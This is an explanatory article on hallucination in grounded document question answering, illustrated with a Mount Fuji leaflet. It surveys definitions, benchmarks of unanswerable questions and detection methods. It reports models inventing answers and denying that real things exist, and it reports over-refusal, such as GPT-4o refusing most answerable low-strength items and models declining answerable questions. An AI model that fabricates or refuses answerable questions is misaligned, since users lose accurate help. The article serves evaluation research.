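# Answers from outside the supplied document: measuring this form of hallucination and how training data affects it

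## What counts as an answer from outside the document

In grounded document question answering, a language model receives a question and a text to answer it from (the *supplied context*), usually with an instruction to use nothing else. This suits contracts, manuals and medical guidelines, where people want answers they can check against a page. But the model also retains a great deal from its training. Researchers call this its *parametric knowledge*, after the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When a model answers from its weights, or makes something up, the answer comes from outside the document. Most researchers class this failure as *hallucination*, a word they define in several incompatible ways.

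Often a program chooses the text that the model is given. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the program searches a collection, such as a firm's help pages, for passages that match the question and puts the best matches into the model's input. These passages can be on the right subject but lack the fact needed to answer. In *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test built on a wiki for the video game Minecraft, the search missed the target passage for 9% of the questions that the wiki answers. A model in a RAG system therefore has to handle questions that its input doesn't answer, even when the collection contains the answer.

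### One leaflet and four questions

Suppose a leaflet about a trail on Mount Fuji contains only this text: "The trail is open from 1 July to 10 September. Each climber pays 4,000 yen at the gate. Climbers who want to sleep in a hut must book in advance." A visitor gives the leaflet to a model and asks four questions.

- **What is the gate fee?** The leaflet states it: 4,000 yen.
- **Can I climb this trail in October?** The word October appears nowhere, but the dates imply that the trail is closed.
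- **How high is Mount Fuji?** It is 3,776 m high. The leaflet gives no height, though a model may well recall it from training.
- **What does a night in a hut cost?** The leaflet gives no price. Suppose that the huts quote prices only by telephone, so that no model can have learned them. Any figure in the answer is then an invention.

A *supported statement* is one that a careful reader could conclude from the supplied context alone, such as the fee or the October closure. An *unanswerable question* is one whose answer the context neither states nor implies, even if the answer is well known. The questions about the height and the hut price are unanswerable in this sense. An *abstention* is a response that reports the information as missing and gives no answer. A *false refusal* is an abstention on a question that the context does answer, such as the one about the gate fee.

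Support by the document and truth in the world are separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The leaflet supports it** | "The gate fee is 4,000 yen." | "The gate fee is 4,000 yen," from an old copy of the leaflet, after the fee has gone up |
| **The leaflet does not support it** | "Mount Fuji is 3,776 m high." | "A hut costs 2,000 yen a night," an invented figure that is also wrong |

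In the outdated leaflet example, the model reads the leaflet correctly, but the visitor still brings too little money because the leaflet is wrong. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) deliberately excludes this kind of error from its test, which checks only whether a statement follows from an identified source. It leaves the quality of the source to a separate measurement.

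An answer can also be true and still contradict the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when its context lists 2001 as the year Google was founded. The answer is correct but unfaithful to the supplied text.

### Why a true answer can count as a failure

Even a correct height for Mount Fuji is a fault if the model supplied it from memory, though marking it down seems harsh. The visitor asked for an answer from the leaflet and will assume the reply came from it. The model gives "3,776 m" and "2,000 yen a night" in the same confident tone, and someone with only the leaflet can confirm neither. A model that fills gaps from memory when its memory is right may also do so when its memory is wrong.

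*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses that people annotated for hallucination. The annotators labelled any information missing from the reference text as hallucination, even if it might be true, such as the name of a local police officer. Niu, Wu and colleagues justified this strict rule by arguing that models get detailed facts wrong fairly often, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. They also tagged the possibly true spans so that people whose applications allow a looser standard could exclude them from the count.

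In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by several neural systems and by the BBC's own journalists. Over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was erroneous, so a strict rule that counts all such material as hallucination would rarely penalize correct information.

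Additions from outside the document have since become more likely to be true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labelled 2,044 summary sentences from a range of models, including GPT-5. About 12% of the sentences had no backing anywhere, and about 9% were true but needed outside knowledge to confirm. So over 40% of the sentences that the document neither implied nor contradicted were true. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different articles and different units (marked spans in the earlier one, whole sentences in this one), but it fits the finding by Maynez and colleagues (2020) that models with more pretraining had the largest share of true additions.

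A strong model's score can now depend more on how true additions are counted than on how often the model invents things. Ding and colleagues classed 6% of GPT-5's sentences as unfaithful and 16% as "not sure". Across all models, most of the "not sure" sentences need outside knowledge.

Some researchers would not count true additions as failures. Maynez and colleagues documented the errors but still argued that a summariser may add background knowledge if the facts are right and the summary is better as a result. They gave the example of a good match report, which reflects an understanding of the sport. They also noted that the field had no consensus on this. I find their position reasonable for sports reports, but much less reasonable when the added fact is a gate fee.

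### How the main definitions sort the answers

The sense closest to the leaflet case comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarisation and some question answering, as those where the output should contain only information from the input. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) using people's demonstrations and rankings. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

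"Made up" describes an invented hut price better than a correctly recalled height. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example of closed-domain hallucination in which a summary includes information that the article did not contain. The example does not require the information to be false, so it can also cover a correctly recalled height. The report contrasts this with open-domain hallucination, where a model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular input.

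In work on summarisation, Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material in the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material that a reader could not infer from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the terms slightly differently, calling output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. It adds that extrinsic output is "not always erroneous".

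The two versions usually agree, but not always. Suppose the model gives the leaflet's 4,000 yen gate fee as the price of a hut. Maynez and colleagues would call that intrinsic, because the model has misused a figure from the leaflet. By the survey's wording it is extrinsic, because the leaflet gives no hut price for the answer to contradict.

*The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" in yet another sense, for output with no grounding in the model's *training data*. A correctly recalled height would not be extrinsic in that sense. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" are comparable between papers only if the papers use the term in the same sense.

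*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes *factuality* hallucinations, which diverge from known facts about the world, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which diverge from the input, the user's instructions or the response's own logic. The height is factually correct, but it is unfaithful if the model was told to use only the leaflet.

Research on question answering has tended to use "hallucination" for both unfaithfulness to the input and factual error. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition, content that the input does not support. They then asked 40 participants to rewrite model answers until they were factually accurate, with Google or GPT-4o to help. Those participants would have left "3,776 m" unchanged because it is accurate, even though the document does not support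 it.

Onami, Kurita and colleagues (2024) built *JDocQA*, a set of 11,600 questions on Japanese public documents, and also used it for fine-tuning. They describe hallucination as models generating "answers that do not appear in context texts", and the target response is "not mentioned in the text" when the document doesn't contain an answer. Taken literally, "appear" would make the correct answer about October a hallucination. They can't mean it that literally, because their dataset accepts numbers that a reader has to calculate from other numbers in the document.

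Ding and colleagues offer the classes that best match the leaflet. Let D be the document, E the world knowledge outside it, and s a sentence from the response. They write D ⊨ s when D logically implies s.

- *Explicitly-Supported*: D ⊨ s, and the document contains an equivalent of each event, relation or state in s. The gate fee belongs here.
- *Implicitly-Supported*: D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent. This covers the October closure.
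- *Out-Dependent*: D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do. This is the class for the height.
- *Fabricated*: D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not imply it. The invented hut price goes here.
- *Contradicting*: D ⊨ ¬s, as with "the trail opens in May".

They add a class for sentences that state no fact, and another for sentences whose label depends on how the sentence is read. The scheme also assumes that D and E never contradict each other, so it has no class for the outdated leaflet.

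*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover all of this with a single definition. The evaluator first specifies three things: a reference world W, which determines what is true; a view V, the part of W available to the model; and a conflict policy P, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Each claim in the response is then judged true, false or unknown, and the response is a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

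Their opening example shows why the choice of reference world matters. A passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is correct about the real world but counts as a hallucination if the passage is the reference world.

The framework is good at exposing hidden assumptions, but it handles the leaflet example badly. If the leaflet is the reference world, both the height and the hut price are unknown, so neither counts as a hallucination. If the real world is the reference, the hut price is false and the height is true. A visitor who wanted only what the leaflet says would count both answers as failures, and neither choice of reference world gives that result. Liu, Gangal and colleagues concede that unknown claims may need their own rules. For grounded question answering, a rule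 for unknown claims is most of the definition, because hallucinations there are claims the document doesn't support, whether or not anyone can show them to be false.

| Definition | "Mount Fuji is 3,776 m high" | "A hut costs 2,000 yen a night" |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, closed-domain | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic, factual | Extrinsic, not factual |
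| *Large Language Models Hallucination* | Unfaithful, factual | Unfaithful, not factual |
| Onami and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Niu and colleagues | Hallucination, with a tag for possible truth | Hallucination |
| Ding and colleagues | Out-Dependent | Fabricated |
| Liu, Gangal and colleagues, leaflet as reference world | Unknown, so not a hallucination | Unknown, so not a hallucination |

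### Two rules a system may work under

Much of the disagreement over the height goes away once the system's operator says where answers may come from. A *document-only* rule limits the model to the supplied context, while a *both-sources* rule also lets it use its parametric knowledge.

Developers use both strict instructions, which limit the model to the supplied documents, and looser ones, which also let it use its own knowledge. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page of advice for people building on its Claude models, suggests telling the model to use only the provided documents and not its general knowledge. For a press release, it also suggests having the model look for a direct quotation to support each claim and remove any claim that has none. The Prompt Index's *Mastering GPT-4.1*, a third-party guide to an OpenAI model, lists a "strict context" setting, with a fixed reply for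 when the context lacks the answer, and another setting that allows internal knowledge.

The document-only rule works best where the document is the authority and may be newer than the model. Suppose the gate fee was 2,000 yen when the model's training ended and the current leaflet gives 4,000. Visitors must pay 4,000, so an answer of 2,000 from the model's training would be wrong. The rule also makes marking simple, because an examiner needs only the leaflet and the response.

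The both-sources rule works best when documents leave out what their writers took for granted, or when an answer needs one fact from the page and another from general knowledge. A visitor who asks how high the mountain is wants the height, and a model that could give it but withholds it is unhelpful. Strictness can also cause unnecessary refusals. When Thakur and colleagues tried a context-only instruction on their Minecraft questions, models declined many that were answerable.

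The right response to the height question therefore depends on the rule. It is an abstention under the document-only rule, such as "The leaflet does not give the mountain's height", and "3,776 m" under the both-sources rule, preferably with a note that the figure is not from the leaflet. The right responses to the hut, fee and October questions are the same under either rule, because neither source contains a price for the hut and the leaflet settles the other two questions.

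Marking is harder under the both-sources rule, because the examiner has to know what the model can answer without the document. Thakur and colleagues deal with this by asking about items added to the game's wiki after a cut-off date and checking whether models can answer without any retrieved text. A test that states no rule is worse than one with either rule, because it penalises models for guessing the wrong rule when its designers never chose one.

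### Borderline cases

A paraphrase clearly doesn't count as an answer from outside the document. "You pay ¥4,000 to get in" shares few words with the leaflet but means the same thing. Maynez and colleagues exclude paraphrase from their definition of hallucination, along with anything a reader can infer from the document.

For inference, Rashkin and colleagues propose a test that works well in practice. Given a source P and a statement s, the examiner asks whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". If the answer is a fragment, the examiner first uses the question to complete it. For example, "4,000 yen" is not a statement on its own, so the examiner tests "the gate fee is 4,000 yen".

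The leaflet supports the answer "According to the leaflet, this trail is closed in October", but not "According to the leaflet, it is illegal to climb Mount Fuji in October", because it covers only one trail and doesn't mention the law. "Book early, because the huts fill up quickly" is a less obvious failure. It is a sensible guess from the booking requirement, but the leaflet doesn't imply it. Niu and colleagues call this *subtle introduction of baseless information*, a category that covers inferred details, insights and sentiments that go beyond the text.

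Arithmetic on a document's figures counts as inference from the document. The leaflet lists a fee of 4,000 yen per climber, so it supports the answer that four climbers pay 16,000 yen. Rashkin and colleagues treat a person's age the same way, so a source that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out.

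Their harder example is the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films. A source gives 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three named films, and a response gives 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical edition.

That extra step is common knowledge, and annotators disagree about when to allow it. "The trail is open in summer" follows from the leaflet only for someone who knows that July is summer in Japan, but almost everyone would accept it. Ding and colleagues give a less clear case, in which an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a green jacket and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would read the two as plainly the same, but other readers would have to look it up.

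Under the annotation rules, knowing what words mean and how people ordinarily use them counts as part of the document, but knowledge of the world does not. An annotator who labels a sentence Out-Dependent must also cite a reliable web page that confirms it. Even "open in summer" counts as depending on outside knowledge, which is a stricter standard than most readers would apply. The advantage is that annotators who know about different subjects should reach the same label.

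Some responses say that the document lacks the answer and then supply it anyway, as in "The leaflet does not give the height, but Mount Fuji is 3,776 m high." This response is not an abstention, since it gives an answer, and under the document-only rule it contains an unsupported statement. However, it does not mislead readers about where the number came from. Scorers could defensibly classify it either way, but they have to decide before marking starts.

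The last case, *premise denial*, is easy to mistake for caution. The model says that the thing asked about does not exist, when its sources only fail to mention it. Suppose the visitor asks what the hut at the eighth station charges, and the model replies that there is no hut there. The leaflet mentions huts without listing them, so the model has no grounds for this reply. If the leaflet had said that the trail's only hut was at the seventh station, the same reply would have been a supported answer.

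Thakur and colleagues asked models how much protection copper horse armor gives in Minecraft, an item that the retrieved pages did not cover. Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer and listing the kinds of armor it did mention. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 armor points, although the item exists and gives 4.

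They do not count a premise denial as a correct abstention, even when the denial happens to be true, because the model did not know enough to make it. Niu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to business records with blank fields. Some models treated a blank field as a "no", and the annotators marked the resulting statements as hallucinations.

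## Writing test questions that the document cannot answer

Suppose someone tests a model on the Mount Fuji leaflet by asking for the gate fee, and it replies "4,000 yen". The model may have read the fee in the leaflet, remembered it from training, or picked out the only sum of money on the page because the question was about money. The reply is the same in every case. Asking what a hut costs, which the leaflet doesn't say, would distinguish a model that reads carefully and abstains from one that picks the nearest price and replies "4,000 yen" again.

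The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) of 2016 paired Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that the paragraphs always answered. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, pointed out that a model could do well on it by selecting the phrase most related to the question, without checking that the text supports that answer. They added 53,775 unanswerable questions and called the result SQuAD 2.0. The best model they tried had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 85.8 on the old version and 66.3 on the new one, after training on each. Human scores dropped only from 91.2 to 89.5.

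Newer models can also answer well when the document contains the answer but make one up when it doesn't. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 correctly answered 95.1% and 96.7% of questions whose answers were in the documents. When the answers were missing, DeepSeek-V3.1 made one up 17.3% of the time and GLM-4.5 did so 2.1% of the time. The two models would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

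Researchers have five main ways of making unanswerable questions, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

### People write questions against a passage

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a *plausible answer*, a phrase of the type the question asks for. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, so the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a tempting wrong answer.

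A worker given the leaflet could write "What does a night in a hut cost?" The leaflet mentions huts and gives a price for something else. "How high is Mount Fuji?" would break the rule, because the leaflet contains no heights that a model could mistake for the answer.

For both programs and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers. Automatic methods produced much easier questions. The best program scored 83.0 F1 when the researchers paired questions with a different paragraph from the same article, and 89.6 when they used rules to swap names, numbers and antonyms, compared with 67.6 on the human-written questions.

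Crowdworkers earned $10.50 an hour for writing the questions, with a suggested seven minutes per paragraph. That works out at about 25 cents a question if a worker wrote all five, or at least $13,000 for the whole set. Checking a question cost more than writing one. Other crowdworkers tried to answer every question in the development and test portions, at about a minute each, and the researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question. At the same wage, that is about 84 cents a question.

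The weakness of this method is that people told to write an unanswerable question tend to write a trick question. In a sample of 100 questions, 21% swapped in a different name, number or date, 20% used an antonym, and 9% added or removed a negation. Only 24% were like the hut price question, where the paragraph doesn't imply an answer. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Mark Yatskar, who found SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions generally easy to detect.

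A model can learn to handle these tricks without learning to notice when the answer is missing. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SQuAD 2.0, then asked it when and where events described in single sentences took place. Some sentences contained a wrong time or place that could be mistaken for the answer. Others contained none, such as "He was arrested for his crimes" with the question "When was the arrest?"

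| Unanswerable questions from | BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | The same, with earlier training on sentence pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| Single sentences, no competing time or place | 28.5 | 75.6 |
| Single sentences, with a competing time or place | 20.8 | 46.4 |

Any person would find the arrest question easy, yet the model did far worse on questions like it than on SQuAD's trick questions. Its score on answerable questions also fell, but by less, from 83.5 to 62.4. The earlier training in the last column used pairs of sentences labelled by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. This training helped a great deal on the new questions but hardly at all on SQuAD 2.0, so anyone who looked only at the SQuAD 2.0 score would have missed the improvement. BERT is old, but its results still show why a test should include more than one kind of unanswerable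 question.

### Search questions whose page has no answer

Real users ask questions to learn something, not to trick anyone, and sometimes the page they have doesn't contain the answer. Natural Questions, a Google dataset, pairs real search queries with Wikipedia pages. Its annotators found no answer on the page for about half of the training queries.

Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, in *CLAPNQ* (2025), combined 2,391 of these unanswerable queries with 2,555 answerable ones. They chose the unanswerable ones at random, but required passages of more than five sentences and the same mix of first words ("what", "where", "who") as in the answerable queries. The unanswerable items took almost no extra work, because Google's annotators had already done it. The answerable ones took trained annotators about five minutes each, and many went through a second round.

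Natural Questions marks no passage for a question without an answer, so Rosenthal and colleagues supplied a random passage from the page paired with the question. Because these pages average about 131 paragraphs, a random one will often have little to do with the question, and it may not contain a plausible wrong answer. These questions can be much easier than the hut question.

Many of the queries are also poor questions. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, re-examined 450 items that Google's annotators had unanimously marked unanswerable. They judged 38% to be ill-formed, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", which names an album without asking anything about it. Another 8% had an answer on the page that every annotator had missed. Only 25% were sound factual questions whose answer was somewhere else, the type closest to the question about Mount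 Fuji's height.

Part of the trouble is that, under the dataset's own rules, annotators could mark a query as unanswerable if the answer was spread over several paragraphs. A tester who supplies the whole page will then penalise a model for correctly combining information from those paragraphs.

Some variants of this method take less work. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes giving a model five irrelevant documents to imitate a failed search. This needs no annotation, but the documents are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Park and Lee, in *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), instead ran real searches and took the top five passages for each question. They labelled a question unanswerable if none of the passages contained the reference answer as a string of text. By this rule, 24% to 35% of the questions in four datasets were unanswerable. The passages are realistic, but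 the labels are rough, because a passage that gives the answer in different words counts as lacking it.

### Questions about facts just outside the document

A language model can write questions that sound as if the document should answer them. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, did this with 2,000 news articles from January to September 2024, as follows:

1. A model lists the claims in an article.
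2. The program blanks out a third of the claims. The model sees the remaining list, but not the article, and fills in the blanks, so it has to invent something that fits. This repeats for each third, over several rounds.
3. The model throws out any new claim that the article or the original list supports.
4. It writes one short question about each claim that is left.
5. It discards any question that the article does answer.

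The result was about 10,200 unanswerable questions, plus about 9,050 answerable ones for comparison. People only had to check a sample, which computer science graduate students did in exchange for free meals.

The typical fault comes from step 2. A question built on an invented claim can assume that the claim is true. One ELOQ question asks how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Vikings' decision to draft him "despite his lack of speed". The article never discussed the decision, so the question is unanswerable, but the question also assumes that Jefferson is slow. A model may respond to that assumption without saying that the article lacks the answer. Scorers then have to decide whether a response that disputes the assumption counts as an abstention.

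UAEval4RAG, the tool presented in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024), takes key phrases from an organisation's documents and looks up recent news about them. A model writes a question and answer from each news story. The tool then searches the organisation's documents for passages related to the question, and a model confirms that none contains the answer. Thakur and colleagues similarly drew on wiki pages newer than their collection. Questions made this way ask about real things, so they rarely contain a false assumption.

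A question meant to be unanswerable may have an answer in the documents that the search missed. A new page can also restate an old fact, so a question based on it may still be answerable. Users of UAEval4RAG should also check which kinds of request they are getting. The tool generates six categories, and only "out-of-database" fits the failure discussed here. The others include gibberish, unsafe requests and requests for photos from a text-only system.

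### Answerable items, altered

Another approach starts with a question that models can answer and then damages it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a single passage, and 100 from *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a set built from over 35,000 annotated passages. It gave each *GaRAGe* question ten passages, at most five of them relevant. It kept only questions that leading models got right before any damage.

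They then wrote 176 instructions for altering the question or the text, in six categories:

- **Missing information:** the text no longer contains a fact that the answer needs.
- **Ambiguity:** the wording allows several readings, and nothing settles which is meant.
- **Contradiction:** the text gives two incompatible facts, such as two revenue figures for the same firm.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something that the text contradicts.
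- **Wrong level of detail:** the question asks for a city's average income, for instance, when the text gives two people's salaries.
- **Not a factual question:** the question asks for an opinion or a prediction that facts alone can't supply.

Each category comes in three strengths. A *low* alteration leaves the question answerable and tests for false refusals. *Medium* and *high* alterations should both lead the model to refuse, but the defect is more obvious in the high ones.

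Applied to the hut question, this method starts with a longer leaflet that includes the sentence "A night in a hut costs 9,000 yen." A medium alteration in the missing-information category deletes the sentence. A low alteration might replace it with "Two nights in a hut cost 18,000 yen, at the same rate for each night", from which a reader can still work out the price of one night. After a deletion, the editor also has to check the rest of the leaflet, because a passage mentioning that hut guests paid 9,000 yen this summer would still give away the answer.

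Four language models made the alterations, and the same four checked every item against seven criteria. An item was kept only if all four approved it. On the ten-passage items, Amazon's Nova Pro approved 98.5% of its own alterations, while the other models approved only 55.5% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet approved 70.4% of its own, while the others approved 96.7% of them. With a single checker, the choice of items would have depended on that model's preferences. The final sets had 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 ten-passage items. A human expert then checked 180 from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-passage sample and 88.3% of the ten-passage sample.

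To score on *refusal accuracy*, a model had to refuse and also choose the right one of six reasons. It got no credit if it refused a contradictory item but gave missing information as the reason. The best scores were 73.0% with one passage (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with ten (DeepSeek-R1). With one passage, models answered the items they should have refused much less often than these scores might suggest. GPT-4o answered 4.3% of them and o4-mini answered 21.5%. The rate could be high with ten passages, where Nova Premier answered 53.7%.

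On the missing-information items, the category most relevant here, models scored between 76% and 98% in the single-passage set. These scores overstate how well the models detect missing information, because the models tended to choose "missing information" whenever they couldn't identify the real problem. GPT-4o scored highest, at 98.2%, but it also refused 62.8% of the low-strength items, which do have an answer. That false refusal rate is a harsh measure, because every low-strength item was deliberately made slightly confusing.

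Most of the cost comes from model calls, since every item needs one call to write it and four to check it. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that artificial defects may not resemble those in real documents, and that all four checkers can miss the same problem. Another weakness is that the single-passage questions are about Wikipedia facts, which models have probably seen in training, so a model may still know a fact after it is deleted from the passage.

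### Documents built from invented facts

All of these methods start with an existing text and then have to establish that something isn't in it. Roig reversed the order in a benchmark called RIKER. A program first fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then uses templates, with no language model, to generate leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. The documents share the same people, so an agent who closes a lease can also appear in a staff evaluation. The database lists everything the documents contain, so a program can look up whether a fact is absent.

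RIKER has two kinds of question about absent facts. *Non-existent entity* probes ask about a person or firm whose name the program could have used but never did, and the right response is "Unknown". *Omitted field* probes ask about an optional detail that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause, and the right response is "N/A".

For the hut question, the database would describe an invented mountain, Mount Torumi, with opening dates, a gate fee and an optional hut price. The program leaves the hut price blank and prints a leaflet much like the real one. "What does a night in a hut on Mount Torumi cost?" is an omitted field probe. If the program could have used the name Mount Hesano but no leaflet does, "What is the gate fee on Mount Hesano?" is a non-existent entity probe. No model can have learned either answer in training, so any price it gives is an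 invention or a misreading.

Each question specifies the form of the reply, such as a number alone, so a program can score the reply by comparing it with the database. This removes the need for an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's responses, and the same reply always gets the same score. Once someone has designed the database and templates, generating a new test takes only computing time. Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings and found that the overall accuracy of the two best models he compared varied by only 1.5 percentage points between sets, while the weakest model's accuracy varied by 6.1 points.

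The "N/A" response can mean either "the lease doesn't say" or "not applicable", and the second meaning comes close to claiming that there is no pet deposit. A scorer who wants to catch premise denials should ask for an unambiguous reply instead.

Having too few probes can also make results unreliable. Only about a tenth of the questions in the main test were probes, so the shortest version had 11. Qwen3-Next-80B gave invented answers to 40.9% of the probes in that version and 9.6% in a longer one, and Roig attributes the difference to the small sample. He later ran a version with 150 probes per set.

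Template documents are also tidier than real ones, so Roig claims only that a system that fails on the benchmark will fail on real documents, and that one that passes may still fail on them.

### Checking the questions

**Questions that are still answerable.** Every method that starts from real text produces some questions that the document can answer. The audits measured slightly different things, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

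| Test set | Who checked | Sample | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Rajpurkar and colleagues | 100 | 7% had an answer |
| Natural Questions, unanswerable part | Asai and Choi | 450 | 8% had an answer; 38% were ill-formed |
| ELOQ | Graduate students, for Peng and colleagues | 216 | 5% had the wrong label, in either direction |
| UAEval4RAG | Three authors, among Peng and colleagues | 100 from each of two datasets | 8% did not fit their category |
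| RefusalBench, one passage | One expert, for Muhamed and colleagues | 180 | 6.9% failed |
| RefusalBench, ten passages | The same expert | 180 | 11.7% failed |

These error rates limit what a test can measure. If 7% of the "unanswerable" questions have an answer, a perfect reader will answer those 7% and appear to have made up the answers. A gap between two models at 3% and 6% then means very little until somebody has read the questions. Those that several strong models answer in the same way are a good place to start. Asai and Choi found cases where a model lost marks for correctly finding an answer that the annotators had missed.

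Reading every question is realistic for a test of a few hundred. Thakur and colleagues reviewed all their candidate unanswerable questions by hand and found that the collection answered none of them, though they dropped 21 for other faults, such as asking about items that the game doesn't have.

If unanswerable questions are worded differently from answerable ones, a model can learn to abstain without reading the document. The standard check is to train a classifier on the questions alone. Asai and Choi's classifier was right 72.7% of the time on Natural Questions, where always guessing the more common label gives 58.9%. On SQuAD 2.0 it reached 63.0%, against 50.0% for guessing. Asai and Choi were surprised that the SQuAD 2.0 figure was so low, but the gain over guessing is about the same on both datasets, at 13 or 14 points.

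Some clues are obvious, as in a Natural Questions query that begins "which of the following" although nothing follows. Matching the first words, as Rosenthal and colleagues did, removes only the crudest clues. A better remedy is to ask the same question of two documents, one with the answer and one without, so that the wording carries no information about the label. With RIKER, one can ask for the pet deposit in leases with and without a pet clause. An altered item can likewise keep its question and change only the passage.

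A model may know the answer to a question that the document doesn't answer, such as the height of Mount Fuji. Such a question counts as unanswerable only if the test requires the model to answer from the document alone.

The simplest way to check whether a model already knows an answer is to ask the question without the document. Using news from after the model's training, as ELOQ does, makes the model less likely to know the answers. But the articles have to be replaced for newer models, and even in the original study, 66 of them predated one tested model's training cut-off. Using invented facts avoids this problem entirely.

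Park and Lee's results show that the choice of questions affects how often a model gives the reference answer when the passage lacks it, presumably from memory. GPT-4o mini did this for 2% of the unanswerable items from Natural Questions and 8% of those from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It gave a wrong answer much more often, and at nearly the same rate in both sets (54% for Natural Questions and 53% for TriviaQA).

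## Detecting statements that the document does not support

A person can easily check a one-figure reply against a leaflet. Longer responses often mix supported and unsupported statements, and a test can produce thousands of these responses. A *detector* is a program or model that labels statements as supported or unsupported by a text. Suppose the visitor asks what to know before climbing Mount Fuji, and the model replies, "The gate fee is 4,000 yen. Mount Fuji is 3,776 m high." A detector should label the fee as supported and the height as unsupported, because the leaflet does not give the height, even though it is correct.

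The methods range from counting words, which costs almost nothing, to paying human readers. Tests with fixed answer formats, such as RIKER, don't require any of these methods.

### Counting shared words

*K-Precision* is the share of the response's words that also occur in the document. The leaflet contains five of the six words in the first sentence of the visitor's answer (all but "fee") and one of the six in the second ("is"), so the whole answer scores 6/12, or 50%. Scored separately, the sentences get 83% and 17%, and the lower score correctly identifies the second sentence as the unsupported one.

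But the measure ignores word order and meaning. The false statement "Each climber pays 10 yen at the gate" scores 100% because the leaflet contains "10" in a date. "Entry costs 4,000 yen per person" is correct but scores only 33%.

K-Precision comes from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), which compared 13 automatic measures with human judgements of 544 responses from GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and two older models. K-Precision had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When used as judges, GPT-4 reached 0.55 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.24. A related measure that also rewards a response for covering more of the document had a slightly negative correlation, because a good answer usually needs only a small part of the document. Now that newer judge models are available, K-Precision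 is best used to choose which responses to read first.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. It receives the document and either a response or one sentence from the response, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Two common ones are MiniCheck and Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, and MiniCheck has versions from 355 million to 7 billion. MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write unsupported claims as training data because human-labelled examples were scarce.

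A good classifier gives the visitor's whole answer a low score against the leaflet, because the leaflet doesn't imply all of it. That score doesn't show which sentence is unsupported. If the tester submits the sentences separately, the one about the fee should score high and the one about the height should score low. A classifier can also recognise a paraphrase and reject "10 yen", which word counting can't do.

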